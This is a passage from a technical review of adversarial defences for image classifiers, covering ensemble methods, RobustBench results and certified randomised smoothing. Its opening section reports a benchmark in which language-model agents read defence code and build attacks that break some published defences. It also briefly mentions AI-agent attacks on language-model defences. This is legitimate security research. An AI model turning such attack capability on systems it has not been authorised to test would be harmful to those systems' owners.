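Language-model agents can read and rewrite a defence's code, so they could in principle make such a change. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 75 defences of image classifiers. Of these, 51 were the original code or independent implementations of published defences, and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the usual L∞ budget. A defence counted as broken if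 its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through four tasks in the order a human expert would. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got this far on the 51 published defences:

| Task | Defences on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
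| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with FGSM | 13 |
| Extend this to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Some of these failures had little to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Masked gradients caused other failures. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the correct remedy. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable part with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave it no useful direction to follow.

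An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the published ones. The best single agent's result on the published defences rose from 21% in the March 2025 version of the paper to 30%, with Claude Opus 4, in the conference version that July. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) also report in the conference version that all their agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Language models have advanced considerably since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

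These results count against a strict reading of Tramèr and colleagues' claim, because agents broke more than a third of the published defences without a person adapting the attack to each one. However, people designed the sequence of tasks, and a standard attack may be enough to break some of the defences once the code runs. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that don't use gradients can break many of them.

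By the same criterion, an attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere must bring its accuracy below 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, which is half its clean accuracy on each. AutoAttack and 500 steps of PGD both left accuracy above these thresholds, but the attack on the averaging copy brought it below them. An agent would therefore have had to adapt its attack, either by suspecting CrossMax and replacing it or by finding another way around the masking.

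The same dispute has arisen over defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that human experts still succeed after automated attacks have failed, while *Claudini* (2026) argues that attacks by AI agents should become the minimum test.

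## Ensembles of robust members and ensembles with guarantees

Most of the ensembles that lost nearly all their accuracy to iterative attacks had fragile members and relied on the differences between them. The best case for ensemble defences comes from two other designs. One combines networks that withstand attacks on their own, usually because of adversarial training. The other has a proof that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the ensemble's prediction.

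Three methods illustrate the first design. In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues combined adversarially trained networks by majority vote. Deng and Mu, in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), proved a theorem about pairs of networks and used it to design the iGAT training method. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Learning from Peers* (2025), proposed collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), in which each member concentrates on the images that the other members classify differently. The table gives the three methods' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

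| Method | Members | Best single member | Ensemble | Gain over the closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 57.6% | 59.8% | 2.2 points over the best member |
| iGAT, added to ADP | 8 | not reported | 40.4% | 4.8 points over ADP alone |
| CEAT | 3 | not reported | 51.8% | 4.0 points over FASTEN, another ensemble method |

Each prediction takes three or eight times as much computation as with one member, and so does each attack step during training if the attack targets the whole ensemble.

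### A vote among adversarially trained networks

Devvrit and colleagues took seven networks, each trained with a different variant of adversarial training, and tested all 35 groups of three. The members of the best group were trained with ordinary PGD training, PGD+HE and TRADES-AWP, and their individual accuracies were 46.9%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Their vote was more accurate than the strongest member, even though the weakest was almost 11 points behind it. Among the groups without TRADES-AWP, the best vote reached 59.2%, compared with 54.9% for the best remaining single network.

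The gain depended on using different training methods. A single TRADES network had an accuracy of 54.1%, and a vote among three of them reached only 54.9%. Replacing one of the three with the much weaker PGD-trained network raised the result to 56.0%. Voting was not always the best rule, however, since summing the logits of three TRADES networks gave 56.4%.

To look for an explanation, Devvrit and colleagues compared the perturbations that PGD made for different networks. The perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.485 for two TRADES networks, compared with 0.2 for a TRADES network and a PGD-trained one. A perturbation that fools one network in the second pair is therefore less likely to fool the other.

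Attacking every possible group takes a lot of computation. A shortcut is to make adversarial examples for single networks and count how many each group would classify correctly by majority vote. The shortcut's ranking of the groups agreed moderately with the true ranking (a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect), and the best group was always among its top three.

The attack behind the 59.8% figure targeted the whole vote by repeatedly attacking the weakest member that still classified the input correctly. Devvrit and colleagues also tested a similar ensemble with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label. Accuracy was 62.6% under RayS and 57.3% under the white-box attack, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

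The test was slightly lenient, though. The paper's stated budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, but its description of the attacks gives 0.03. Its figures for single networks are also higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists TRADES-AWP at 56.2% and PGD+HE at 53.7%. The ensemble would probably lose about a point in the leaderboard's test. Devvrit and colleagues compare their ensemble's 59.8% with the leaderboard's 56.2%, but the fairer comparison is with the 57.6% they measured themselves.

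### The 2023 error theory

Deng and Mu wanted to explain why an ensemble of adversarially trained networks should be more robust than one such network. They argue that adversarial training smooths a network's outputs, which makes it harder to separate similar pictures from different classes, which they call ambiguous pairs. A network that classifies one picture in a pair correctly will often give the other the same label.

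An invented pair shows how a second network can help. The table gives the probability of "cat" when cat and dog are the only classes:

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 |

Network 1 labels both pictures "cat" and network 2 labels both "dog", so each makes one mistake. Their average is right both times because each network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If both networks were biased towards "cat", averaging would neither help nor hurt.

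The theorem states this as an inequality between expected error rates. For two networks h₀ and h₁, combined by averaging their probabilities or taking the higher one for each class,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{h_0,h_1}\big[\hat R(a,\, h_e)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\hat R(a,\, h)\big],$$

where a is an ambiguous pair, h_e is the ensemble, h is a single network and R̂ is the share of the pair that a classifier gets wrong. The proof covers multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, and assumes that their losses curve only slightly. It also assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one picture of the pair correctly with a high score and gives the other the same label with a lower score.

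This last assumption is the weak point under attack. Suppose the wrong answers were the more confident ones, so that the two networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 for the cat picture, and 0.70 and 0.45 for the dog picture. The average would then be wrong both times. An attacker tries to produce such confident errors. The theorem covers a fixed set of pictures, not the worst perturbation an attacker could find for each, so it gives no lower bound on robust accuracy. It also compares two networks with a single network of the same kind, which has only half as many weights as the pair.

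### Training with iGAT

The training method iGAT starts from an existing ensemble and continues its training in three steps:

1. Attack the whole ensemble with PGD to produce adversarial examples.
2. Give each example to one member, favouring those that already handle it best.
3. When the ensemble is wrong, penalise the most confident wrong prediction that any member makes.

For the second step, iGAT ranks the N members by the probability they give the correct class. The member with rank r receives the example with probability

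$$p_r = \frac{2^{\,N-r}}{2^{N}-1}.$$

With eight members, the best one receives an example about half the time and the worst one 0.4% of the time. In a test with ADP under PGD, accuracy was 46.3% with the rule above, 42.6% with random assignment and 41.3% when examples went to the members weakest on them. Without the penalty in the third step, accuracy was 42.3%.

Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 members at a budget of 8/255 against 20-step PGD, an L∞ attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, AutoAttack and a black-box attack called SignHunter. The starting ensembles must already have included adversarial training, because ADP and DVERGE without it kept almost no accuracy at this budget. iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under PGD from 39.6% to 46.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. The paper's claim of improvements "up to 17%" refers to this gain in relative terms.

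The other changes under AutoAttack were small. DVERGE rose from 39.2% to 39.5%, and on CIFAR-100 an ensemble trained with a method called CLDL fell from 15.5% to 14.4%. A short PGD test can greatly overstate robustness. When a GAL ensemble used its members' highest probability for each class instead of their average, accuracy was 32.0% under 20 steps of PGD but 9.3% under AutoAttack. Under this rule, the gradient for a class comes from only one member at a time, which may have hindered PGD.

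### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

Li and colleagues start from the observation that if two members of a three-member ensemble disagree about a picture, the third may decide the answer. When training member a, CEAT therefore gives more weight to pictures on which members b and c differ. With h_b and h_c as the probabilities that b and c give the correct class, the added loss is

$$e^{\,\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\big\|f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

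where x̃ is the adversarial version of x. The squared term penalises member a for changing its output under attack. With μ = 5, the weight is about 33 if b and c give 0.9 and 0.2, but only 1.6 if they give 0.9 and 0.8. A similar term for clean pictures preserves ordinary accuracy.

CEAT makes its training examples by attacking the ensemble's averaged output. Li and colleagues tested an ensemble of three ResNet-20 members. Its accuracy was 59.3% under PGD, 60.0% under the momentum method and 54.6% under PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, each run for 20 steps, and 51.8% under AutoAttack. Giving clean images more weight raised clean accuracy from 85.7% to 89.1% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.7%. Li and colleagues did not use an attack that adjusts to the individual members, such as MORA.

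Their ablation test shows that the collaboration itself contributed little:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FASTEN, the strongest earlier method | 81.2% | 51.4% |
| Plain adversarial training on the ensemble's examples | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| With both penalties but equal weights | 85.3% | 58.4% |
| With both penalties and weights based on disagreement | 85.7% | 59.3% |

Plain training already beat FASTEN by almost 5 points, and weighting images by disagreement added less than 1. The plain ensemble is surprisingly strong. Yang and colleagues also adversarially trained three ResNet-20 members, but their ensemble scored about 8 points lower both on clean images and under PGD at nearly the same budget. They used more steps and restarts and a different training procedure, but an independent test of CEAT would still be useful.

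CEAT took slightly longer to train than FASTEN but less time than the other methods compared. Li and colleagues also tried an ensemble of four identical members and one of three members with different depths. Both were about 53% accurate under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues describe the extra computation for a fourth member as significant.

### Would one larger network do better?

None of the three papers compares its ensemble with a single adversarially trained network that has as many weights as the whole ensemble. RobustBench offers some indirect evidence. In April 2026, a single network led its CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ perturbations of 8/255:

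| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 5 | One WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, two networks | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, two networks and a mixing network | 95.2% | 68.1% |
| 71 | Three ResNet-50 networks | 86.0% | 51.6% |

The best ensemble, MixedNUTS, was 4.0 points behind the leader. It combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with another network to improve clean accuracy. MixedNUTS had 1.9 points more clean accuracy but 1.0 point less robust accuracy than a single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images, which ranked one place higher.

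The leaderboard does not cover every kind of ensemble. RobustBench excludes randomised models, and a hard vote would suit its standard AutoAttack test badly.

The leaderboard also lists three methods that use no extra training data with both a WideResNet-34-10 and a WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide and has about four times as many weights. The larger network was only 0.7 to 0.8 points more robust in each case. Devvrit and colleagues' vote of three networks gained 2.2 points over its best member, so combining different networks may be a better use of extra weights than widening one. This is the strongest argument for such ensembles, though it compares results from different tests.

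Single networks benefit more from size when they have more training data. One method that adds a million synthetic images reached 56.7% with a PreActResNet-18, 60.7% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.2% with a WideResNet-70-16. The leading network trained with 300 million synthetic images. A vote among several networks of that quality might do better, but it would need several times as much computation.

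Small leads on the leaderboard can also disappear under a better attack. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to a trained network, appeared to raise the top network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack that used BPDA to get past the filter reduced this to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the same picture. If f is any classifier, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise η changes every pixel value:

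$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one. The vote can therefore change only gradually. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below

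$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With p_B set to its highest possible value, 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". The radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No attacker can change the answer with a smaller L2 perturbation, even with full knowledge of the network.

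The defender estimates p_A by using one batch of noisy copies to find the most common class and a second to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound is no higher than 0.5, the system gives no answer. Because the bound comes from a sample, the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote establishes only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

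More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so certifying larger perturbations lowers ordinary accuracy.

### What an ensemble adds to smoothing

The proof makes no assumptions about f, so f can be an ensemble. The ensemble helps if it classifies more of the noisy copies correctly than a single network does. If three members are each right on 80% of the copies, their errors are independent and there are only two classes, a majority vote is right on 89.6%. With σ = 0.5, the radius then grows from 0.42 to 0.63. Real members make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Under the same assumptions, if each member were right on only 40% of the copies, the vote would do worse, at 35%.

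*CEAR*, published in June 2026, applies this idea to ensembles of five networks. Each member trains with a different amount of noise and learns from the softened outputs of a teacher network, as in defensive distillation. The method extends *DENL* (Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi, 2023), an ensemble that combined different architectures and added noise to the input to hide the exact logits from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

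The next table compares CEAR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a single smoothed network and of SWEEN, an earlier smoothed ensemble. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least R. The version of CEAR in the table gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy.

| Noise σ | Radius R | One network | SWEEN | CEAR |
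|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 22% | 30% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 8% |

At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, CEAR's certified accuracy is 12 percentage points higher than the single network's. SWEEN already gains 9 of those points, so most of the improvement comes from simply using an ensemble. CEAR's additions matter more at larger radii. A version that trains all members with the same noise level and combines them with a geometric median did slightly better at 0.5, with a certified accuracy of 51%.

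Classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 33 seconds with one network and 162 seconds with the weighted version of CEAR. These times are too short to include classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image, so full certification would take many times longer. *CEAR* does not compare its ensembles with a single network of the same total size.

Some of the published figures need checking. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. This is impossible, because any picture certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

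### Above the certified radius

A certificate covers only its own norm and radius. To use an L2 certificate against L∞ perturbations, the defender must cover the largest L2 change an L∞ attacker can make, which is about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255. At a radius of 1.75, CEAR's certified accuracy is 10%, compared with 3% for the single network. These are valid lower bounds on accuracy under the L∞ budget used on RobustBench, but they are far below the accuracies that the best uncertified networks keep under attack.

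Testers still need attacks to find out how much accuracy a certified ensemble keeps beyond what its certificate guarantees. For a smoothed ensemble, the attack should use EOT over the noise and target all the members together.

CEAR's attack test uses three parts of AutoAttack to make adversarial examples for one member at a time, then tries them on the ensemble. At an L∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, these examples succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% against SWEEN. Attacks on the single smoothed network succeeded 97% of the time, but they targeted it directly, while the ensembles faced only transferred examples. The 46% figure is therefore weak evidence of how CEAR would withstand an attack on all five members. Clean accuracy was 81% in this test but at most 76% in the weighted version's certification tests, so the tests probably used different settings and their results cannot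 be combined into a range.

RobustBench lists a single, small network for which both bounds are available. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 32.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.7%.
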